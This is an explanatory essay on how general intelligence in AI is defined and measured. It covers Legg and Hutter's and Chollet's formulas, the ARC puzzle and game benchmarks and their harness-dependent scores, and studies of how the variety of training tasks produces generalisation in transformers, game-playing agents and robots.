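Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster, but the adult can do more. They reasoned that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that solving it eventually may take no more than trying every possibility. Intelligence, on their view, is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows, and to do so in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

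Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

- *π* is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn them as it goes, and a slow learner may miss rewards that come early.
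- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If the only two environments were a guessing game with a complexity of 3 bits and chess with a complexity of 10 (real chess would need far more), their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward of 1 at chess and nothing in the guessing game would score about 0.001. A crude learner that earned 0.5 in the guessing game and nothing at chess would score 0.0625, or 64 times as much. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple learning program for much the same reason. That program only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, but this helps a little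 in almost every environment.

No computer can calculate *K* exactly, so the formula works better as a definition than as a test. The weights are also open to dispute, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for choosing them. Describing a hospital would take an enormously long program, so an agent's performance there would count for almost nothing, although people care far more about hospitals than about guessing games.

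The formula also combines coverage and adaptability in one number. Because Legg and Hutter placed no limits on the agent's internal workings, an agent built with a good strategy for each of a great many simple environments could score as high as one that had to discover those strategies itself.

### Chollet's definition

AI researcher François Chollet proposed a measure that counts a system's head start against it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a chosen range of tasks. For each task, the measure is roughly

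skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the final figure is an average over the tasks, weighted by how much people value each one. Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system has before it starts training on the task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty measures how much the test demands beyond what the system started with and what was enough to do perfectly in training. Chollet expressed all three as fractions of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough.

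Suppose that program is 1,000 bits long, and two systems each start with 100 bits of relevant knowledge and reach a skill of 1. One gains another 300 bits from practice, which leaves 600 bits that neither its starting knowledge nor its practice supplied. It scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The other practises on nearly every case that could come up and gains 850 bits, which leaves only 50. It scores 0.05 / (0.1 + 0.85), or about 0.05. An ordinary test of skill would rate the two systems as equal, but by Chollet's measure the first is almost 30 times as intelligent.

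These figures are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones exactly, because Chollet's formula depends on the same shortest-program length as Legg and Hutter's. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he rejects a single scale for all possible minds. He thinks researchers must first choose a range of tasks, which for now should be the range people can handle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all people mean by the word.

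### Whether data can buy skill without generality

Chollet's definition rests on the argument that unlimited data can make a system highly skilled without making it any more general. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. The same inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in another way. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, but the program was useful only for similar board games.

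The next premise, which is hard to deny, is that builders can put skill into a system directly. An engineer who writes out a chatbot's answer to every expected question has made a skilled program, but the intelligence involved was the engineer's, and few people would call the chatbot intelligent.

Chollet then argues that training data can substitute for the engineer's work. He imagines a program that stores every situation it has seen along with the right action, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough closely spaced examples, it could master any task for which developers can generate unlimited data, such as a video game. But it can handle only situations that differ slightly from its examples, and its rule for judging similarity is fixed. More data therefore fills gaps in the area it covers without making it better at handling situations outside that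 area.

François Chollet concludes that even great skill at a task known in advance is not evidence of generality. A test of generality has to control for priors and experience, and its tasks must be new to both the system and its developers.

The argument works for the lookup program but is less secure for neural networks. Training a network changes which inputs it treats as similar, so new data could also change how far it generalises. Chollet argued from empirical evidence that networks behaved like lookup programs. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, ordinary players found strategies that reliably defeated it. He allowed that later forms of deep learning might generalise more strongly, but said that high skill alone would not show that they did.

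Chollet's argument is also mainly about adding more data for one task. It shows that data can raise skill without raising generality, but not that this always happens. Adding many new kinds of task is different from adding another million games of chess, and his lookup program gives no reason to expect the same result.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to test for the kind of generality he had in mind. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule, which might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it exactly to a new grid. Chollet avoided language and school knowledge, and tried to use only ideas that people may be born with, such as objects, small numbers and basic geometry. He wrote most of the puzzles by hand so that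 nobody could find a single program that generated them, and he kept some private.

He acknowledged that he had not measured how much generalisation each puzzle required or shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else. He also thought it might be possible to solve the puzzles with unintelligent shortcuts.

The first good results on the puzzles came partly from methods whose skill Chollet would attribute to built-in knowledge or training rather than general intelligence. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the top score was 53.5%, from programs that adjusted their weights on each test puzzle's examples before answering. Base language models still did poorly, but models trained to reason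 at length before answering began to make progress.

The Foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the original. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% among 15,154 competition entries. The winning team trained a fairly small model, with 4 billion weights, on computer-generated puzzles. Since then, large commercial models have nearly reached the maximum score. ARC Prize's *Results* table lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

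There is direct evidence that training came to cover these puzzles. The puzzle files represent colours as numbers. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, its prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the numbers, but the model's reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. A developer could go much further by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers by computer and train on the successful attempts, millions of times. The Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not anyone intended it.

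### ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can choose from a few actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and their designers deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed at the first attempt.

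A player's score depends on the number of actions it needs. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

where the human figure is roughly that of the median player who finished the level, and the ratio can't exceed 1.15. If people take 10 actions and an AI takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. This makes the score a fairly direct measure of adaptability, although it counts only actions in the game and not the reasoning between them.

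When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two models that came soon afterwards, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The models finished levels without learning rules that would have helped them with the next. They also sometimes mistook a new game for a familiar one, so their wide knowledge may even have been a hindrance.

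OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is perhaps the clearest real example of a system that covers a wide range of tasks but adapts poorly to new ones. The Algorithmic Bridge's commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* contrasts the model's impressive results in research mathematics and programming with its score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

Some of that weakness came from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the harness discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost early observations. The model did better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers it fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not a harness made for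 the benchmark.

ARC Prize now publishes two sets of scores, which is why the figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 differ so much. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and leaves the model to decide which notes to keep. Astra scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. It scored 96.7% on the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so most of the difference seems to come from memory.

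TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a very large gain. The adapter may be fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human players also kept their memories between turns.

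### Adaptability or wider coverage

One explanation for the gain is that the models became adaptable. Astra had to discover each game's rules and goals, yet with the adapter it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes a step change both in solving new environments and in how efficiently the model learns to solve them.

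Alternatively, training may have come to cover this kind of game, as it had covered the grid puzzles. The format of the private games is public, so a developer could build thousands of similar games for a model to practise on. The Foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but ARC Prize does not discuss Astra's training data in its analysis of the model. A model with that much practice would still have to discover each game's rules, but it would begin with a good idea of what such games usually contain.

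A harness can raise a system's score on one task without making the system more general. In one game, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% when researchers gave it a harness with hand-made strategies. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without that harness.

More recent entries in the *Results* table, dated October and November 2026, make it possible to compare the puzzles with the games:

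| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |

The table gives one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model without naming the harness, so these scores should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%. The models in the bottom two rows solve about four-fifths of the puzzles but fail almost completely in the games. Whatever made them good at inferring rules from grids did not make them good at learning in general, which is what Chollet would have predicted. The top three models are good at both, perhaps because they are more adaptable or because their developers covered both formats.

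Astra's results are hard to explain by memorised solutions, and they suggest that it adapts quickly within this family of games. How far that ability extends is unknown. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

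The two explanations can also both be true. A model that practised on thousands of varied games might become truly good at learning new ones, which is roughly what people who believe in broad data expect. Chollet's formula would still count much of that practice against the model as prior knowledge, but the ARC-AGI-3 score does not, because it starts counting only when the game begins.

It doesn't count computation either. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with similar accuracy on ARC can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Astra used actions more efficiently than the human players did, but it cost much more. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $18 for each game they completed.

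### Ng's account of piecemeal progress

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, describes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* how developers broaden models' abilities by training them on one kind of task after another. Like Silver and Sutton, he attributes the first large gain in generality to the variety of human text. Progress became more laborious after developers had used nearly all the open text on the web. To improve a model's knowledge of one area of healthcare or one programming language, they find or generate relevant data, clean it and train the model on it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks repeatedly.

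This is like adding templates for new forms, or what Cyc's developers had to do for the Cleveland Clinic. Ng contrasts it with how people learn. A person can generalise to a much wider range of tasks, despite having read vastly less than a language model and practised far less on simulated websites. He suggests people may benefit from continuous feedback or better ways of representing what they see, but says much of the explanation is still unknown.

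The Foundation's paper gives a similar account of reasoning models, which it says can automate work in a field only if the underlying model knows enough about the field and a computer can check the answers exactly. Human reasoning, by contrast, is not limited by knowledge of the field, according to the paper. That seems overstated, since a good lawyer may reason badly about engineering.

Ng's letter is an experienced observer's description, not an experiment. It shows that developers add data field by field, but not how much each addition helps with other fields. Ng thinks models generalise to a limited degree, and measuring how much would require a controlled comparison. If practice with a browser also helped a model learn unfamiliar office software, then adding data field by field would make the model more adaptable as well as widen its coverage.

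### Whether people are general

People are the usual standard for generality, but they may not be very general themselves. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that evolution specialised people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and that people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever. Because an ordinary computer can easily beat him, they conclude that he is good at chess only by the low standards of humans.

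Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A brain can't do well in every possible environment, but in principle it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

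Goldfeder and colleagues' reply is correct, but it doesn't settle much. Most possible problems have no learnable pattern and no practical use. They also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet had already pointed out that real-world problems are far from a random selection, so one method could still do well on most of those that matter. The chess example shows that people are fairly weak at chess, not that they can learn only a narrow range of things. Carlsen could also learn to cook, drive and speak Japanese, which a chess program could not.

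Goldfeder and colleagues' practical proposal is stronger than their argument about people. They want the field to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would judge a system by how fast it acquires new skills. Listing everything it can already do would be endless, because there is no limit to the number of possible tasks. They expect the best results from specialised systems, on the grounds that one system with limited resources is unlikely to be the best at folding both proteins and laundry. (They also doubt that next-word prediction is the best route.)

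This is close to Chollet's definition, as they acknowledge, though they object to calling it general and don't want human performance to be the standard. But they measure intelligence by how fast a system learns, while Chollet also accounts for what it already knew. A system that has practised on thousands of grid games will learn the next one quickly, but that doesn't show whether it could learn anything else as fast. To find out, researchers would have to test it on tasks its developers had not prepared it for.

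## How variety in training produces generalisation

Practice on many tasks can prepare a learner for a new one if it leads the learner to a rule that all the tasks share. Whether that happens depends largely on how much storage it takes to memorise each task separately. Suppose a program has to find the goal in mazes without loops. It could store a route for each maze, at about 50 bits per route, but those routes would not help in a new maze. Or it could store a rule, to follow the wall on one side, which always works in such mazes but might take 2,000 bits to write as a program. For 10 mazes, the routes take only 500 bits, less than the rule. The two take equal space at 40 mazes, and at 1,000 the routes take 50,000 bits while the rule still takes 2,000.

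Training puts a neural network under similar pressure, although the network doesn't count bits. It has a limited number of weights, and many training procedures penalise large ones. With 1,000 mazes, only one example in a thousand reinforces an adjustment that helps in a single maze, while nearly all of them reinforce an adjustment towards the shared rule. Adding mazes therefore slows memorisation without slowing the learning of the rule. The network may still learn something in between, such as turning right because most of the goals happened to be on that side.

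### Baxter's bound

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, which first appeared in 2000, Baxter (2011) worked out how many tasks a learner needs before it can acquire a useful inductive bias from them. The learner faces an "environment" of related tasks, such as recognising particular handwritten characters, with a fixed probability of meeting each one. It receives *n* tasks and *m* examples of each, and uses them to choose a restricted set of candidate solutions in which it will search for the answer to any new task. For handwriting, a good set would contain only solutions that first straighten a tilted image, since this helps with every character.

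For a neural network, Baxter assumed that all the tasks share a set of *W* weights, which turn the input into *k* features. Each task then has its own *k* + 1 weights for combining those features into an answer. He proved that features that work on the training tasks will, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, do almost as well on average on new tasks from the same environment (within a margin *ε*) if

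*n* ≥ O( (1/*ε*²) · [*W* log(1/*ε*) + log(1/*δ*)] )

*m* ≥ O( (1/*ε*²) · [(*k* + 1 + *W*/*n*) log(1/*ε*) + (1/*n*) log(1/*δ*)] )

where O(…) leaves out constant factors. If *ε* and *δ* stay fixed, the number of examples needed per task grows like *k* + *W*/*n*. Every task has to supply enough examples to settle its own few weights, but the tasks divide the cost of the shared weights among themselves. With 10,000 shared weights and 10 features, and ignoring the constants, the trade-off looks like this:

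| Tasks, *n* | Examples per task, *k* + *W*/*n* | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 110,000 |

Learning 100 tasks together takes barely more data than learning one. But the first inequality requires the number of tasks to grow with *W*, so in this example about 10,000 tasks are needed before the theorem guarantees that the features will work on a new one. A learner trained on only 100 tasks can learn them all and still have features that suit only those tasks. Training on enough different tasks gives the learner features that suit the whole environment, and it can then adapt to a new task with only about *k* examples, here about 10 instead of 10,010.

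These are upper bounds, so a learner may need much less. Taken literally, they would require a network with a billion shared weights to train on about a billion tasks. Baxter also described an experiment he ran with Peter Bartlett, in which a learner developed a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

The theorem also applies only if new tasks come from the same environment, with the same probabilities, so it doesn't cover a learner that practises on handwriting and then has to recognise speech. Even within the environment, it covers only the average error. If the average error on new tasks is 0.02, as many as a tenth of them could still have an error of 0.2 or more. And a learner can only choose a good bias if one is available to it. Baxter calls the range of available biases the "hyper-bias", and somebody has to choose that range,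 for example by choosing an architecture. He argues that this is often much easier than choosing the right bias directly.

### A threshold in the number of tasks

A language model can often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines how this ability depends on the number of training tasks, using a problem simple enough that the best possible answers can be calculated.

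Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The transformer receives inputs *x*, which are also lists of eight numbers, each paired with a target. To produce a target, Raventós and colleagues multiplied each number in *x* by the matching number in *w*, added up the results and added random noise with a variance *σ*² of 0.25. The transformer has to predict each target from the pairs before it, up to a total of 16 pairs. For each training run, they picked *M* hidden lists at random from a bell-shaped distribution and used only those, with fresh inputs and noise every time. They then tested the transformer on new lists from the same distribution.

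There are two natural ways to estimate the hidden list. One amounts to looking it up among the training tasks:

*ŵ* = Σᵢ *pᵢ* *w*⁽ⁱ⁾, with *pᵢ* = exp(−*Eᵢ* / 2*σ*²) / Σₗ exp(−*Eₗ* / 2*σ*²)

Here *w*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the *i*-th training task and *Eᵢ* is the sum of its squared errors on the pairs seen so far. The estimate is an average of the training tasks, in which those that fit the pairs well count for far more. The other method, ridge regression, makes no use of the training tasks:

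*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

*X* holds the inputs seen so far, *y* holds their targets and *I* is the identity matrix. This finds the list that best fits the pairs, and the term *σ*²*I* shrinks the estimate towards zero when there is little evidence.

The difference is clear when each task is defined by a single number, *w*. Suppose training included only *w* = 1 and *w* = −1, and the new task has *w* = 2. The first pair is *x* = 1, *y* = 2. The lookup method compares squared errors of 1 and 9, puts almost all its weight on the first training task and gives 1. Ridge regression gives 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. After 16 such pairs, ridge regression gives 1.97, while the lookup method still gives 1 and would do so however many pairs were added.

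The lookup method gives the lowest possible error on the *M* training tasks, so it is what the training objective rewards. Ridge regression is the best predictor for tasks from the whole distribution. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the lookup method, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks rose further, it moved towards ridge regression and became much better than the lookup method on new tasks, though its training error was higher than the lookup method's. Every run used 128 million sequences in total, so the improvement came from the variety of tasks and not the amount of data. The transformer saw each task about 2 million times when there were 64 tasks, and about 3,900 times when there were 32,768.

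Raventós and colleagues then kept the number of tasks fixed and gave the transformer more sequences for each. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra data made it more like the lookup method and worse at new tasks. The effect reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that threshold, extra data brought the transformer closer to ridge regression and made it better at new tasks. More data of the same kind can therefore help or harm generalisation, depending on how varied the data already are.

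The transformer still beat the lookup method when the researchers blurred each stored task by the amount that gave the best results on new tasks. This suggests that the transformer was not just looking up tasks that were too numerous to remember precisely. When the researchers doubled the length of the hidden list from 8 to 16 and again to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with length, so the threshold did not come from covering that space densely.

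The threshold also depended on the network. For a smaller transformer, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making that network deeper or wider raised the threshold, as one would expect if greater capacity makes memorising easier. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

Every "new" task in this experiment is a regression problem of the same form. The transformer became adaptable within one family of tasks, and the experiment does not show how many families it would need to train on to adapt more widely. The number of tasks is also hard to apply to language because, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a clear way to divide text into tasks and count them.

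### Why the transition happens

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) later reported the same transition consistently across several settings, including one about drawing balls from urns.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) explains the shift from memorising to generalising partly by how long each method takes to form. The part of the network that carries out the general method takes about the same time to form however many tasks there are, while memorising takes longer as the number of tasks grows. Past a first threshold, the general method therefore appears first. A second threshold probably arises because the network can no longer store and retrieve so many separate tasks. This fits what Raventós and colleagues saw in small transformers. Below the threshold in that study, the models first approached ridge regression and later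 drifted back towards the lookup method. The time they took to get closest to ridge regression grew with the number of tasks, *M*, roughly as *M*^0.47, so four times as many tasks made it about 1.9 times as long. Above the threshold, the models did not drift back, even with four times as much training.

The same pattern appears in models simple enough to analyse exactly. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on the training tasks falls steadily however many distinct tasks there are. Error on new tasks rises during training with 10 distinct tasks but falls throughout with 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner with fixed features to one that can adjust its features to the data. In its experiments, the number of tasks rose from 24 to 192 while the total amount of data stayed the same. Both learners got better at new tasks, but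 the one with fixed features became less accurate on its old tasks in exchange, a trade-off the other mostly avoided.

All of this concerns the number of tasks of one kind. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that researchers also use "task diversity" for the number of different kinds of task, such as straight-line and curved relationships. This second meaning is closer to what people mean when they call web text broad. The paper cites experiments from 2025 in which transformers got past an early plateau sooner when trained on several kinds together than when trained on each kind alone. But there is less theory about this sort of diversity, and the paper says that theory doesn't clearly explain when and how it helps.

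A large number of tasks can also come from a small part of the possible range. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each task as a direction, or a point on a sphere. It trains a transformer on tasks from a cap around one pole and tests it on tasks around the opposite pole. The transformer succeeded only once the cap extended to about 120° from its centre, and this angle hardly changed with the number of dimensions. On an ordinary sphere, such a cap covers three-quarters of the surface. So the transformer could generalise to a region that contained no training tasks, but only when the training tasks covered most of the rest of the sphere.

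### Data statistics and transformers

The pattern in which examples arrive matters too. In the experiments in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), in-context learning emerged when the data contained a great many rare classes and items came in bursts instead of being spread evenly. The effect was stronger when an item's meaning could change with context. Natural language has all these properties. The name of a minor politician may appear twenty times in one article and then not for months, and "it" refers to something different in almost every paragraph.

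Such data would favour learning from the context because a network gains little by storing a fact about an item it will rarely meet again, and a stored meaning is no use if the meaning keeps changing. When the item does come up, the surrounding text usually contains several other instances of it to learn from. Storing the answer in the weights works well when items are common and their meanings are fixed. In the initial experiments, the two kinds of learning traded off against each other, and no model did both at once.

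The same data produced in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a running summary. This may be because a transformer can refer back directly to any earlier item, though this result alone doesn't establish that. In this case the ability required both the data and the architecture, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it came from the data.

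### New levels of a video game

Reinforcement learning shows a similar dependence on variety. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple video game called CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Software generates the levels, so there is an almost unlimited supply. The researchers trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one on a new level every time. Every agent got 256 million time steps of practice, and they tested each one on levels it had never played. They did this with a basic three-layer convolutional network and with a deeper one known as IMPALA. The only reward in the game comes from reaching the coin, and the scores are out of 100:

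| Training levels | Basic network, training levels | Basic network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, both networks had almost perfect scores in training but failed about a third of the time on new levels. All the agents practised for equally long, so the improvement down the table comes from variety. The two networks did equally well on new levels after training on 100, but after training on 4,000 the deeper one scored more than 17 points higher. It also did slightly better with 2,000 training levels (90.9) than the basic network did with an unlimited number. A better architecture could therefore replace a great deal of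 variety, but only once there was some variety in the training levels.

Extra capacity can help a network that can't yet carry out the shared rule, but it can lead a network that already can to memorise instead. The CoinRun result is therefore probably compatible with the finding that greater capacity raises the threshold in regression. The basic CoinRun network probably lacked the capacity for the general skill, since it scored only about 90 even on levels it had practised once there were thousands of them.

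The number of levels needed depended on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 1,000 mazes scored 92 on those and 68 on new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 mazes. Cobbe and colleagues also narrowed the gap without adding levels. With 500 CoinRun levels, covering random patches of the screen and penalising large weights both helped, but making some of the agent's actions random helped most. Some of these methods add variety within the same levels. Random actions, for example, put the agent in positions it would never otherwise reach.

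*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on the training levels. In many games, training scores also rose as the training set grew beyond a certain size, although more material would ordinarily be harder to master. The researchers attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which easier levels teach skills that help with harder ones.

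The team also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, in which an agent reached each level only by finishing the one before. This resembles how people usually play console games and how researchers had usually tested agents on Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress, but when the team shuffled the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

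Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, so "generalisation" here means playing new levels of a game the agent already plays. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which trained across a vast range of simulated tasks, is closer to a test of generalisation to new games. Adding more levels also doesn't vary the features that all the levels share. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so even though the last agent played roughly two million levels, we can't tell whether it learned to fetch coins or to run to the right.

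### Three dimensions and two

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, asked whether an agent that understands words in some combinations will understand them in others. Their agent followed short instructions, such as "find a toothbrush", in a simulated room, and its fairly standard network was the same in all the experiments. After practising "find" on every object and "lift" on only some, it could follow instructions to lift the others almost without error.

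"Not" was harder. In these trials the room contained two objects, and an instruction such as "find a not box" meant going to the other one. The researchers taught the agent negation with a limited number of words and tested it on words it knew only from ordinary instructions:

| Words used to teach "not" | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with other words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
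| 100 | 91% | 78% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the agent trained on six words fetched the object it should have avoided more often than not. The researchers suspect that it had learned "not box" to mean any of the other five objects in its training. That interpretation works perfectly in training, but it becomes harder to learn as the number of words grows.

Hill and colleagues then gave the agent logically the same task in two kinds of world. It practised putting three objects on a bed and lifting seven others, and in the test it had to put those seven on the bed. It was almost perfect in training in both worlds, but in the test it succeeded 40% of the time in a flat grid seen from above and 63% of the time in a three-dimensional room seen from its own viewpoint. On a different task, which required combining colours and shapes in new ways, it scored 91% in the grid and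 97% in the room, a difference that could easily be chance with only five agents in each condition.

Most of the 3D room's advantage over the flat grid on the bed task came from a view that moved with the agent, rather than from richer scenery. When the researchers gave the flat grid a moving view, the agent's success rose from 40% to 60%. In the original grid, the agent could appear in any of 81 squares and had to learn to recognise its situation in each, whereas the moving view kept it in the same place on the screen. Control experiments suggested that this constancy mattered, and that merely hiding part of the grid did not have the same effect. The moving view improved generalisation by removing variation irrelevant to the task, so variety does not always help in itself.

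Another comparison gives better evidence that rich experience helps. Hill and colleagues trained one system to pick out an object, such as a red ball, from a single image of a 3D world, and another to walk up to the object in that world. On new combinations of colour and shape, the first was right 80% of the time and the second 100%. The second system saw each object from many distances and angles, which the researchers describe as implicit data augmentation. But the second system also learned from reward, while the first learned from correct labels, so the varied views may not explain the whole difference.

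Lampinen, a member of the team, later cited this result as evidence that variety can help generalisation even when it is unrelated to the skill being tested, since varying the view helped agents combine words. He cites a similar finding that the variety of words in a sentence pattern affected how well a language model learned the grammar. If this holds widely, counting the relevant tasks will understate how much broad data contribute. Hill and colleagues note, however, that although their agents extended what they already knew to new combinations, none of the experiments tested whether the agents could learn something new quickly.

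### Robots in unfamiliar places

Demonstrations for a physical robot are slow to collect, so it matters whether generalisation comes from their variety or their quantity. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 human demonstrations and 15,000 test runs on real robots. People used a hand-held gripper to demonstrate pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat, and a neural network learned to imitate the recorded movements.

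To test how the number of training objects affects performance, the researchers collected about 120 demonstrations with each of 32 bottles for one task and 32 computer mice for the other, all in one place. They trained 21 versions of the system for each task, varying the number of objects from one to 32 and the share of demonstrations from a small fraction to all of them. They tested each version five times on each of eight new objects, where a score of 1 means that the robot did every step perfectly. Scores were above 0.8 with 8 training objects and above 0.9 with 32. With more objects, the robot also needed fewer demonstrations of each one. Using only an eighth of the demonstrations made the pouring much worse with 8 bottles, but made almost no difference with 32.

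Results for new places were similar, though progress was slower at first. Each extra room or table improved the robot's performance in places it had never seen, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping, and using all of them worked about as well as using half. Performance roughly followed a power law in the number of places and objects, so each doubling changed it by roughly the same proportion.

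The researchers then used these results to plan the data for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. They recommend collecting data in about 32 places, with a different object in each and 50 demonstrations of each object. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in eight new places with new objects.

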